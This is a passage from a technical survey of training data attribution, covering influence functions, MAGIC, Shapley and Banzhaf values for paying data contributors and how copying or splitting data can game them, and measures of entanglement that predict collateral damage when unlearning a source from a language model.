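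Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, proposed applying the leverage correction to every example. They tested it on five classification tasks using images, e-mail and sound, with logistic regression models that they could refit exactly. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data at a time. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the change, while the corrected ones nearly matched it. The two methods agreed when examples far outnumbered weights, or when a strong penalty kept the weights small. In least squares without such a penalty, the leverages add up to the number of weights, so when a model has nearly as many weights as examples, almost every example has high leverage.

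### When a source is many documents

A source usually contributes many examples, and influence functions estimate the effect of a group by adding up the estimates for its members. One calculation per example is therefore enough to estimate the effect of any group. The three points show that this sum can be wrong even when each individual effect is exact.

| Points removed | Influence-function estimate | Each point corrected for leverage, then added | True slope |
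|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | 1.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One (1, 1) | 2.56 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Both (1, 1) | 2.78 | 2.87 | 3.00 |

Removing one of the (1, 1) points raises the slope by 0.27, but removing both raises it by 0.67, which is more than twice as much. Once one copy has gone, the other has more leverage and lies further from the new line. (Duplicated sources cause trouble for any method that judges each source alone.)

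For a line, we can calculate the group's effect correctly with a Newton step, which recalculates the curvature without the whole group before dividing. In a larger model, this requires inverting a new Hessian for every group, which adding the individual effects was supposed to avoid. Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that the sum of corrected effects stays close to the Newton step if different examples affect nearly separate directions in the weights, with an error bound that grows with the square of the number of examples removed. Articles from one newspaper share subjects and style, so they may well break this condition. However, the corrected estimates were also accurate in the logistic regression tests that included clusters of similar examples.

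*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that an earlier correction for groups improved the predicted movement of the weights but left out how the result responds to that movement. The paper adds a term for this interaction, which can also discount an example whose effect overlaps with those of examples already in the group. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) adds that a group's total influence can hide structure within the group. For instance, a newspaper's crime reports might raise the loss on a question by as much as its sports pages lower it, so the newspaper's total influence is zero.

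### What changes in a neural network

The derivation assumed that training reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Sindlinger and colleagues note that developers rarely train networks until the loss stops falling, so the gradients don't cancel and the equation we differentiated doesn't hold. The loss may also be flat in some directions, so that the Hessian has no inverse, or curve downwards in others, where the formula can move the weights the wrong way.

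Practitioners can repair the Hessian, for example by adding a positive constant to the curvature, but this changes what they are estimating. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by Bae and colleagues, who found that practical influence calculations can track a different quantity from the leave-one-out effect. That quantity is roughly how the trained model would change if the example had less weight and a penalty kept the model near its current state. This may be useful, but the reference model is retrained from scratch and may end up quite different.

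A large model's Hessian is also too big to store, let alone invert, because a billion weights give it a billion billion entries. A common approximation, K-FAC, treats the curvature of each layer as a product of two much smaller tables. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million. EK-FAC improves on K-FAC by passing through the data again to correct the amount of curvature in each direction. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran both on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four GPUs. That result concerns speed and memory, and they checked accuracy only on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

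### Differentiating through the whole training run

The alternative, unrolled differentiation, does not assume that training reached a minimum. It calculates how each training step passed an example's effect on to the next. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) proved that ordinary influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training runs for long enough, under certain conditions that do not include convexity. This may explain why influence functions sometimes work in networks that break their usual assumptions. In experiments, unrolling tends to be more accurate than influence functions but takes more computation.

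*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, April 2025) showed how to do the calculation exactly for large training runs. The method treats training as one long function, with the examples' multipliers as inputs and a chosen result as the output. It starts from the finished model and works backwards. At each step it reloads the state of the training run and the batch of examples, calculates how much each example in the batch affected the result through that step, and carries the remaining sensitivity back to the previous step. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions over all steps.

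In the earlier model with a single weight, working backwards attributes 1 of the final weight of 5 to source A. Subtracting that 1 gives 4, the correct weight without A, whereas subtracting A's logged update gave 3. Adding the effects of A and B still gives the wrong result for removing both. The same calculation attributes 3 to B, so it predicts a weight of 1 without either source, but the weight would have stayed at 0.

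Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by dropping random parts of the training data, retraining, and measuring the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses on test examples. A score of 1 means the predictions put the retrained models in the right order. With a random 1% of the data dropped, MAGIC scored 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, while the best existing methods, including EK-FAC, scored about 0.25. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the others scored no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses correctly, while the other methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude.

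These results are strong, but a withdrawn source differs from a random 1% of the data. Its documents resemble each other and may make up far more than 1%. MAGIC is also still a first-order estimate, so it can miss the bend we saw in the slope example, and its accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%.

The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the multipliers changes the influence only slightly. If counting an example 1% less shifts the result by some amount, counting it 2% less should shift the result by about twice as much. Many standard training routines fail this condition, though developers can often modify them to meet it. An easy workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting model as the starting point. The calculation then leaves out what the model learned in those steps, which is a problem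 if they included the source.

The main obstacle is that explaining each result takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One result on the image classifier took only 15 minutes on a single GPU, far less time than the rival methods needed. But the computation grows in proportion to the number of results, while the rival methods need roughly the same amount however many results there are.

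*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, September 2026) reduces the computation this takes. One backward pass can handle any weighted combination of results as easily as a single result, so one pass is enough to get the influences on the average loss over a thousand questions. To estimate the influences for each question separately, the method measures a small number of informative combinations and reconstructs the rest from what the questions have in common.

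With 50 backward passes for 500 test examples, their method scored 0.34 on an image classifier and 0.39 on a small language model, again with 1% of the data dropped. Full MAGIC, with 500 passes, scored 0.91 and 0.995. Doubling the passes to 100 raised the sketched scores to 0.45 and 0.55. The method is more accurate than random combinations with the same number of passes, but with a tenth of full MAGIC's passes it still loses most of the accuracy.

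### Explaining one model or the training procedure

MAGIC's high scores depend on another choice. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed every source of chance in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Normally these vary, and two runs on identical data produce different models. If $f$ is the actual result of a run and $\hat f$ is the prediction, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

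$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\underbrace{(\hat f-\mathbb E[f])^2}_{\text{reducible}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(f-\mathbb E[f])^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

A better method can shrink the reducible part, which is the distance between the prediction and the average result. The irreducible part is the spread of the results around their average. No attribution method can trace this spread to the data, because the data were the same every time.

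In the single-weight model, suppose a coin toss decides which source comes first. The weight ends at 5 if A goes first and at 4 if B does. The best single prediction is 4.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time. Removing A changes the weight from 5 to 4 if A went first, and changes nothing if B did. On average A raises the weight by 0.5, although its effect in any one model is either 1 or 0.

Whether to hold the randomness in training fixed depends on the purpose. A newspaper that wants to know whether its articles made a particular chatbot repeat a falsehood needs an answer for the run that produced that chatbot. Someone who wants to predict the result of retraining, with a new initialization and data order, needs an answer for the training procedure. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging accurate single-model estimates over many runs gives the answer for the procedure, but that the answer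 for one model can't be recovered from the average.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained networks to fit a curve and found a data point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. They therefore propose measuring how the whole distribution of results changes, not just the average. *f-INE* (2025) similarly defines influence by how easily a statistical test could distinguish models trained with the data from models trained without it. This fits the formal definition of unlearning, which also compares distributions of models.

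Randomness in training also makes the estimates hard to check. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that the noise from retraining often overshadows the effect of removing one example. Averaging over many runs helps, but it takes much more computation. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 models to measure the effects of just 50 examples on a small GPT-2 model. Each of 50 random seeds required one model trained on all the data and 50 trained with one example missing.

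### Do the estimates match retraining?

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) investigated why methods that follow the training run make errors. They replayed runs with one example missing from one step and compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. The largest correctable error came from how existing methods treated the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. The methods assumed plain gradient steps, but developers mostly use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each weight's step separately.

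When Deng and colleagues accounted for AdamW, the rank correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.83 for a GPT-2 model at a moderate learning rate. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate they tried, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. Most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps that followed the example, so the influence of data seen early in a long run is harder to estimate than that of data seen near the end. They also derived a warning signal that requires no retraining. In small image models, its correlations with the size of the error were between 0.83 and 0.89.

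Liu and colleagues compared this corrected method with MAGIC on GPT-2, removing 50 training sequences one at a time. The corrected method scored 0.845 and MAGIC 0.833, so an approximation that needs less compute can match the exact derivative. But the run had only 16 training steps, using 512 short sequences in batches of 32. According to Deng and colleagues' own analysis, such a short run is a favourable case.

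Influence is much harder to estimate for pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution on language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. Its method learns small adjustments to a model's internal activations that imitate the effect of training on different subsets of the data. It then works out which examples would best explain those effects, assuming that the effects add up and that few examples matter for any one output. Its scores were the best in the comparison but only 0.16 to 0.18, while a gradient-based method scored 0.11 to 0.13. Estimates with scores this low contain some information about what retraining would do, but far too little to replace it.

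The methods also give conflicting results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 of them on 35 fine-tuned language models. Some used gradients, and others used a model's internal states, a separate model's measure of similarity in meaning, or shared words. The rank correlation between gradient methods and methods based on similarity in meaning was negligible. Even among gradient methods, adjusting for the Hessian changed the overall ranking a great deal, although the adjusted and unadjusted scores often agreed on which of two examples mattered more. The methods can't all be accurate estimates of the same effect, but low agreement doesn't show which one is right. Schoenegger and Roth warn that somebody acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Both sides could do this in a lawsuit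 over how much a publisher's data contributed to a model.

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a controlled test of whether influence functions find the right kind of data. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each grammatical pattern, such as the reflexive pronoun in "The boy hurt himself", they also trained a model on the same text with every sentence containing the pattern removed. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the model trained without the pattern got wrong, and checked whether the sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed.

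On average, influence scores were higher for the filtered-out sentences than for the rest, but the results varied widely. In the largest models, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the tested pattern when it was a phrase such as "there are few", but at most 30% did when it was a reflexive pronoun. Many of the apparent misses were still loosely relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". A plain keyword search found reflexive pronouns perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tests. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three influence methods. Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model on each version of the text and shuffled the data differently for each, so chance could account for some of the differences between the full and filtered models.

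Facts were harder to trace. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten highest-scoring training sentences for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned just one. The estimates could be wrong, or they could correctly reflect how the model learned, because sentences that mention only Paris are far more common and may make "Paris" a likelier answer in general. Removing the highest-scoring sentences and retraining would help settle this, but Sindlinger and colleagues instead removed the sentences they expected to matter.

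## Dividing credit among overlapping sources: Shapley values

Even an exact leave-one-out effect can mislead when sources overlap. If two newspapers print the same agency report, the model loses nothing when only one withdraws, but it loses the report when both do.

The Shapley value deals with overlap by also counting what a source adds when other sources are missing. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among players. In 2019, Ghorbani and Zou applied it to training data under the name Data Shapley.

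### Adding the sources in every order

Suppose we have three sources, A, B and C, where A and B are copies of each other. We train a model on each combination of sources and score it on a test. A model trained on no data scores 0. A model trained on A, B or both, without C, scores 6, and one trained on C alone scores 3. A model trained on C plus A, B or both scores 10.

Now we add the sources one at a time and credit each with the rise in the score when it arrives. The credit depends on the order:

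| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Average | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.67 |

The averages are the Shapley values. In general, source $i$ has the value

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ sources and $v(S)$ is the score of a model trained only on the sources in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in $S$ come before $i$. For source A and $S=\{C\}$, it is 1/6, which matches the single row in which A arrives just after C and adds 7.

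Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, list four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the score of the full model, here 10.
- Symmetry: two sources that always add the same amount get the same value, as A and B do.
- Null player: a source that never changes the score, whatever it joins, gets zero.
- Linearity: if the score is a sum, for example over several test questions, a source's value is the sum of its values for the parts.

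Dropping A from the full set changes nothing, but A is not a null player, because it adds 6 or 7 whenever it arrives before B.

### High value, no removal effect

The next table compares what actually happens when sources are missing with the predictions we get by adding up the individual figures.

| Sources dropped | Leave-one-out effects, added | Shapley values, added | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
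| A | 0 | 3.17 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 3.67 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 6.33 | 7 |
| A and C | 4 | 6.83 | 4 |

A source can therefore have a high Shapley value and no removal effect. Neither column gives the effect of removing a group. The leave-one-out effects include none of the loss from dropping both A and B, and the Shapley values overstate the loss from dropping both A and C. Treating A and B as one source doesn't fix this, because their joint Shapley value would be 6.5, the average of the 6 they add alone and the 7 they add after C, while the loss from removing them is 7.

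Scoring the retrained reference gives the loss from removing a group and takes only one extra training run. Exact Shapley values require a model for every combination of sources, which takes far more computation, and they still don't directly measure the effect of removal.

### Sampling orders

Three sources can be combined in seven ways, but 20 can be combined in about a million, so Data Shapley samples random orders instead of training on every combination. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Fast-DataShapley*. It adds the data in a random order, retrains after each addition and records the change in the score. It repeats this for many orders and averages each source's changes. To save time, it stops partway through an order once adding more data barely changes the score, and gives the remaining sources zero credit for that order.

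Truncation relies on diminishing returns. In the order C, A, B, stopping after A is correct because B adds nothing. But in the order A, B, C, a rule that stopped at the first source to add nothing would stop at B and miss the 4 that C adds. A safer rule is to stop only when the score is close to the full model's.

Sun and colleagues propose training a second model, an explainer, to predict the Shapley values for any new test example. They have to train many models on subsets of the data to build the explainer, but none afterwards. On image datasets, their shortcuts made the explainer's training more than 100 times faster. But the explainer gives values for a fixed pool of training data, so an operator would need a new one whenever a source joined or withdrew.

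### Estimates from one training run

Wang and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, looks at how much each training step lowers the loss on a chosen test example, and divides that improvement among the training examples in the step. To first order, training example $z$ gets the credit

$$\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,z_{\text{test}})\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z)$$

The product is positive if the update that helps the model with $z$ also helps it with the test example. Adding up the credits over all steps gives the value of $z$.

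This first-order formula has no term for the other training examples, so copies of an example in the same step don't share credit. A second-order version subtracts an amount for the overlap between an example and the rest of its batch. On a small GPT-2 model, the first-order version added almost nothing to the training time and usually predicted the change in loss at each step to within 10%. The second-order version was within 4% but roughly doubled the training time. Both versions need the test examples before training starts, unless the developer saves checkpoints and uses those for a rougher estimate.

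The error figures cover single steps, and the method uses the actual weights at each step. Unlike MAGIC, it doesn't track how a missing example would have changed later steps. If A and B appear in different steps, whichever comes first may get most of the credit, because the model then has less to learn from the other. The values then reflect the order used in that run, whereas the original Shapley value averages over all possible orders.

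Wang and colleagues derived their formulas for plain gradient steps. Ding, Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026). They first valued the same data under plain gradient steps and under Adam, using sampling with retraining, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. Sampling noise could explain part of the disagreement, but the low correlation suggests that an example's value depends heavily on how the developer trains the model.

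The adapted method kept 95% of the normal training speed. Its values correlated at above 0.99 with the measured effects of single Adam steps, compared with 0.84 for the older formula. This comparison is strong evidence that the approximation works within a step, but it doesn't test the effect of retraining without the example.

### Using locality and large numbers

Two papers from 2026 reduce the computation by assuming more about the problem. *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that some models use only a small part of the training data for each prediction. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, labels an image based on the most similar training images. For each test example, the method calculates Shapley values only among the training examples that the model uses, called the "support set". It also trains on each distinct subset once and reuses the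 result for every test example that needs it.

The method assumes that examples outside the support set barely change what the others contribute. Yang and colleagues proved that the error in a value is at most half the total size of these changes. In the three-source example, leaving out C would give A and B a value of 3 each. C changes A's contribution by at most 1, from 6 to 7, so the error in A's value can be at most 0.5. The actual error is 0.17.

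For a nearest-neighbour classifier on images of handwritten digits, the method cut training runs from 1,126 million to 0.9 million, and its values correlated at 0.84 with those from ordinary sampling. Across four types of model, correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. They were weaker for a graph neural network, where all examples influence shared weights. Yang and colleagues warn that the approximation may be worse in densely connected models, which would include large language models.

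Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, instead study what happens when there are many sources. Suppose source $i$ has $m_i$ examples and the average source has $\bar m$. When it joins $k$ others, it makes up roughly $m_i/(k\bar m)$ of the data. The score changes by about that fraction times $c_i$, a number that measures how much the score benefits from a shift towards this source's kind of data. Averaging over all values of $k$ gives

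$$\phi_i\approx\frac{m_i\,c_i}{\bar m}\cdot\frac1n\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{n-1}\right)$$

The sum in brackets grows like $\log n$, so a source's value shrinks in proportion to $(\log n)/n$ as more sources join. An estimate with a small error can therefore be useless, because the value itself may be even smaller. Tamine and colleagues show that sampling stays accurate relative to the value if the number of sampled orders grows faster than $(n/\log n)^2$, which is about 21,000 for 1,000 sources.

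The formula assumes that the other sources are independent draws from one population, so it does not cover deliberate copying. It also assumes that the score depends smoothly on the mix of data and not on its amount, so doubling every source would leave the score unchanged. Tamine and colleagues tested the formula only on synthetic data with up to 3,500 sources. Three standard estimators came closer to it as the number of sources grew, which supports the mathematics but is little evidence about real training runs.

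### Paying contributors: which score?

The Shapley value is best suited to dividing payments. If a buyer paid 10 for the example model and divided the money by leave-one-out effects, A and B would get nothing, although the model would score only 3 if both were removed. Dividing it by Shapley values would give both copies a share, and all the shares would add up to exactly 10. Sun and colleagues propose this kind of scheme, in which each provider gets revenue in proportion to its value.

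But the shares depend on which score is used, and a task usually has more than one reasonable score. Squaring every score in the example turns 3, 6 and 10 into 9, 36 and 100. The models keep the same ranking, but C's share of the total rises from 37% to 46%. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that switching between mean squared error and its square root has this kind of effect, even though both rank models in the same order.

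Very small groups cause another problem, because a regression with 100 coefficients has no unique solution on 80 records. The analyst must either modify the method for such groups or count them as worthless. On one credit dataset, changing which groups were treated as too small could change the median record's payment by about five times the average payment. Diehl and Wilson also show that a dishonest analyst can easily search through defensible scores for the one that pays a favoured group the most.

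*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) compared how training examples rank when their value is measured by accuracy and when it is measured by F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. With Shapley values, the rank correlation was 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset but −0.47 on a credit dataset, where examples that ranked high under one score tended to rank low under the other.

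One reply is to change how we average the scores. *On the Usage of Gaussian Process for Efficient Data Valuation* (Bénesse, Mesana and colleagues, 2025) separates any valuation into a score for each subset and a rule for combining those scores. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, uses the same scores as the Shapley value but gives every subset equal weight.

| Rule | Weight on joining 0, 1 or 2 others | A | B | C | Total |
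|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.67 | 10 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 10.25 |

With many sources, most subsets contain about half of them, so the Banzhaf value gives little weight to tiny groups. On the credit dataset, using it instead of the Shapley value raised the correlation between the two rankings from −0.47 to 0.87. But on one of the eight datasets, the correlation was lower with the Banzhaf value (0.40) than with the Shapley value (0.67). Diehl and Wilson found the Banzhaf value much more stable than the Shapley value when they changed the treatment of small groups, but about as unstable when they changed the score itself.

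No averaging rule can determine what the buyer should value. The contributors could agree on a score before anyone calculates the payments, which would at least prevent the analyst from choosing a score to favour someone.

### Paying contributors: copies

Payment also gives contributors a reason to submit the same data twice. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the example of two sellers with identical data, who each get half the money. If one of them submits a second copy under another name, that seller gets two thirds.

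In the three-source example, if A's owner submits a second copy, the owner's total rises from 3.17 to 4.17 and B's value falls from 3.17 to 2.08, even though the model is no better. Without B, however, copying would lower the owner's total from 6.5 to 6.33, because A adds more after C than before it. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) shows that the Shapley value is open to this manipulation in games with diminishing returns, where a source adds less the more data there already is.

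A contributor can also gain by splitting data instead of copying it, which *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls a "shell company attack". Suppose two companies each hold 100 examples, and a few dozen are enough to train a good classifier. Each company gets half the credit. If one of them divides its examples among four subsidiaries, there are now five interchangeable sources, and the company that owns four of them gets 80% of the credit.

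Han and colleagues found that the Banzhaf value removes the gain from copying. In the example, A's owner has a total Banzhaf value of 3.25 with or without the second copy, and further copies lower that total. The honest owner of B still loses credit, because the second copy reduces B's value from 3.25 to 1.63.

Banzhaf values also don't add up to the money available, and scaling them to fit brings back the incentive to copy. Before the second copy, A's owner has 3.25 out of a total of 10.25, and so gets 32% of the money. Afterwards the total is only 8.75, so the owner gets 37% with the same 3.25. A market that uses Banzhaf values must either leave some money undistributed or reward copying to some extent.

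The other solution is to change the score. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tested this with two parties who pooled images of digits. One party had zeros and eights, and the other had twos and eights and submitted up to four extra copies of its data. When the score was accuracy, the copier's combined Shapley value rose with every copy and the honest party's fell. With a redesigned score, the two parties' values stayed equal.

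*Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) proposes a similar change for markets in which sellers supply individual variables to a prediction model. Its score depends on how much the model relies on each variable, and the payments still add up to the budget. This is better than scaled Banzhaf values if the market can use such a score, but it restricts what the buyer can use the values to measure.

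### Selecting training data

For choosing training data, the values only need to separate useful examples from harmful ones. Wang and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, and found that about 16% of the texts had negative values. A model retrained without those texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. Filtering with influence functions also helped, but slightly less.

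Ding and colleagues obtained smaller gains when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 88.8% after removing the lowest-valued 10% of the training data, 87.0% after removing a random 10%, and 85.6% after removing the highest-valued 10%. Removing the lowest-valued 30% beat random removal by only 0.8 percentage points, or about seven of the 872 test reviews.

Shapley values can select good training examples without being accurate. In Yang and colleagues' digit experiment, using a support set of three neighbours produced values that had a correlation of only 0.62 with those from ordinary sampling. Yet training on the top 10% of examples by these values gave an accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 60.0% for the top 10% by ordinary sampling. A larger support set raised the correlation to 0.90, but accuracy was 70.5%.

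Selecting sources by Shapley value can also go wrong when some are copies. A filter that dropped every source with a value below 3.5 would drop both A and B, and the score would fall from 10 to 3. Dropping only one of them would leave the score at 10. If there were room for only one source, choosing the one with the highest Shapley value would mean keeping C, which scores 3 alone, although A or B would score 6. Dropping one source at a time and recalculating the values helps, but it takes more computation.

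### Deciding on a removal

A removal request leaves less room for approximation, because the operator needs to know what this particular model will lose. Suppose A withdraws first and B withdraws a month later. The first withdrawal leaves the score at 10, and the second takes it down to 3. A and B started with the same Shapley value, so that value could not have told the operator which withdrawal would do the damage. Once A has gone, B's leave-one-out effect rises from 0 to 7 and its Shapley value from 3.17 to 6.5, so the operator has to recalculate both after every withdrawal. (The same redundancy can occur among fine-tuning examples that teach one unwanted behaviour.)

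Shapley values can overstate the damage from removing one source, even when nobody has submitted copies. In the large-sample formula, a source's value is its average effect across small and large pools, but removing it from the finished model involves only the largest pool, where it makes the least difference. With 1,000 sources, the Shapley value is about 7.5 times the leave-one-out effect.

Wang and colleagues' in-run values measure a source's contribution during the actual training run, but they don't predict what the model would have learned from the remaining data without that source. If the training data contain a close substitute, a source may have a high in-run value even though the model would lose little if retrained without it. These values could still help an operator choose which sources to leave out in retraining tests.

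## Predicting the damage before removal: evidence on entanglement

The retrained reference shows what a model should lose when an operator removes a source. Unlearning usually damages more than that, because it changes weights that other knowledge also depends on. An operator can't predict this extra damage just by knowing how much the model depends on the source.

Researchers have looked in the model's structure for signs that removal will cause damage. Localization concerns where a body of knowledge sits among the weights. Entanglement is the degree to which two bodies of data share representations or parameters. Suppose a model stores everything about one town's council in a single layer, but uses the same weights for the next town's council. That knowledge is both localized and entangled. If it were spread over every layer, in weights used for nothing else, it would be neither localized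 nor entangled.

### Measuring entanglement

To measure shared representations, researchers run each document through the model and average the activations at one layer over its words. The result is an embedding, a point in a space with perhaps a thousand dimensions. They then measure how much the forget set's cloud of points overlaps with the retain set's.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed a score that compares the spread within the clouds with the distance between their centres. Later papers call it the variance entanglement score:

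$$E=\frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j\in F}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_F\rVert^2}{\frac12\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_F-\mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $R$ is the retain set, $F$ is the forget set and $\phi_i$ is the embedding of example $i$. The mean embeddings of the two sets are $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$, and $\mu$ is the mean over all examples. A high score means that the embeddings within each set are widely spread and the two sets' means are close together, so the sets are more entangled.

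The score uses only averages and spreads, so it can't tell apart clouds that have the same centre but different shapes. The sliced 2-Wasserstein distance compares whole clouds. It projects both clouds onto a line, sorts the projected points, pairs the lowest with the lowest and so on upwards, and averages the squared gaps. It then repeats this for many random lines:

$$SW_2^2\approx\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(a^{(l)}_k-b^{(l)}_k\right)^2$$

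where $a^{(l)}_k$ and $b^{(l)}_k$ are the $k$-th smallest projections of the forget and retain points onto line $l$, with $n$ points in each cloud and $L$ lines. A large distance means less entanglement. The method is popular because, as *Leveraging Optimal Transport via Projections on Subspaces for Machine Learning Applications* (2023) explains, sorting is all it takes to compare the clouds along each line.

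With embeddings of a single number, we can calculate both measures by hand:

| Forget points | Retain points | Variance entanglement score | Squared sliced distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 0.22 | 36 |
| 5, 7 | 7, 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 4, 12 | 7, 9 | undefined (same centre) | 9 |

Neither measure has a natural threshold. Zhao and colleagues' forget sets scored between about 310 and 1,612 on one image dataset. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) reports scores from 0.02 to 92 for language models, using a version of the formula without the ½. A score of 20 therefore means little by itself, but comparing the scores of several forget sets in one model can help.

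Overlapping clouds also give only indirect evidence of what an update will do. The product of gradients that In-Run Data Shapley uses to assign credit is a more direct measure. Under gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its error on the forget set, a large positive product between the forget set's gradient and the retained data's gradient means that forgetting damages performance on the retained data. *Confess What You Know* (2026) used this product to study forget requests that include text the model never saw. That text accounted for most of the damage to performance on the retained data. Its gradient overlapped broadly with the retained data's gradient, while the gradient of memorized text overlapped little. The model also had nothing to forget from the unseen text, so including it did damage without removing anything.

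### Same data, different models

Zhao and colleagues tested whether entanglement makes unlearning harder in image classifiers. They built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement scores, and checked how closely each unlearned model matched the retrained reference's accuracy on forgotten, retained and new images. Every method did worse when entanglement was high. Methods that train the model to give wrong labels to the forgotten images did worst, probably because retained images with similar embeddings then get wrong labels too.

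But these forget sets contained different images, which could differ in more than entanglement. Zhao and colleagues also found that most methods have more trouble with examples that the model has memorized. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* that entangled examples tend to be more memorized in language models. Comparing forget sets therefore can't show which property causes the trouble.

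In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt kept the data fixed and varied the model. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. The forget set was every article classified as biology, about 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment were the adjacent data, and the remaining articles were the retain set.

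They varied the entanglement with selective gradient masking, which steers what a model learns about one subject into a small reserved group of weights. They trained six models, applying the masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. As that share rose, biology became more separate from the other subjects on both measures above and on a third. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models are closer to two clusters than to a smooth scale.

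Wybitul and colleagues then tried to remove biology from each model with three methods, none of which used information about how the models had been trained. Weighted gradient ascent trains the model on retained text while raising its loss on biology, especially on words it predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularization also trains on retained text, but pushes the weights away from their old values. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on biology text towards random directions. They compared the models at the point where each one's loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which raises perplexity by about half.

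| Method | Retained text: cost in the most entangled model, relative to the most separated | Adjacent text |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times, with overlapping error ranges | Same direction, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

The result for weighted gradient ascent is the most convincing, because the separated models did better on both kinds of text and the two clusters were clearly separate. RMU's fourfold difference matters less in practice, because RMU reduced performance on retained text only about a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularization did, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the separated ones.

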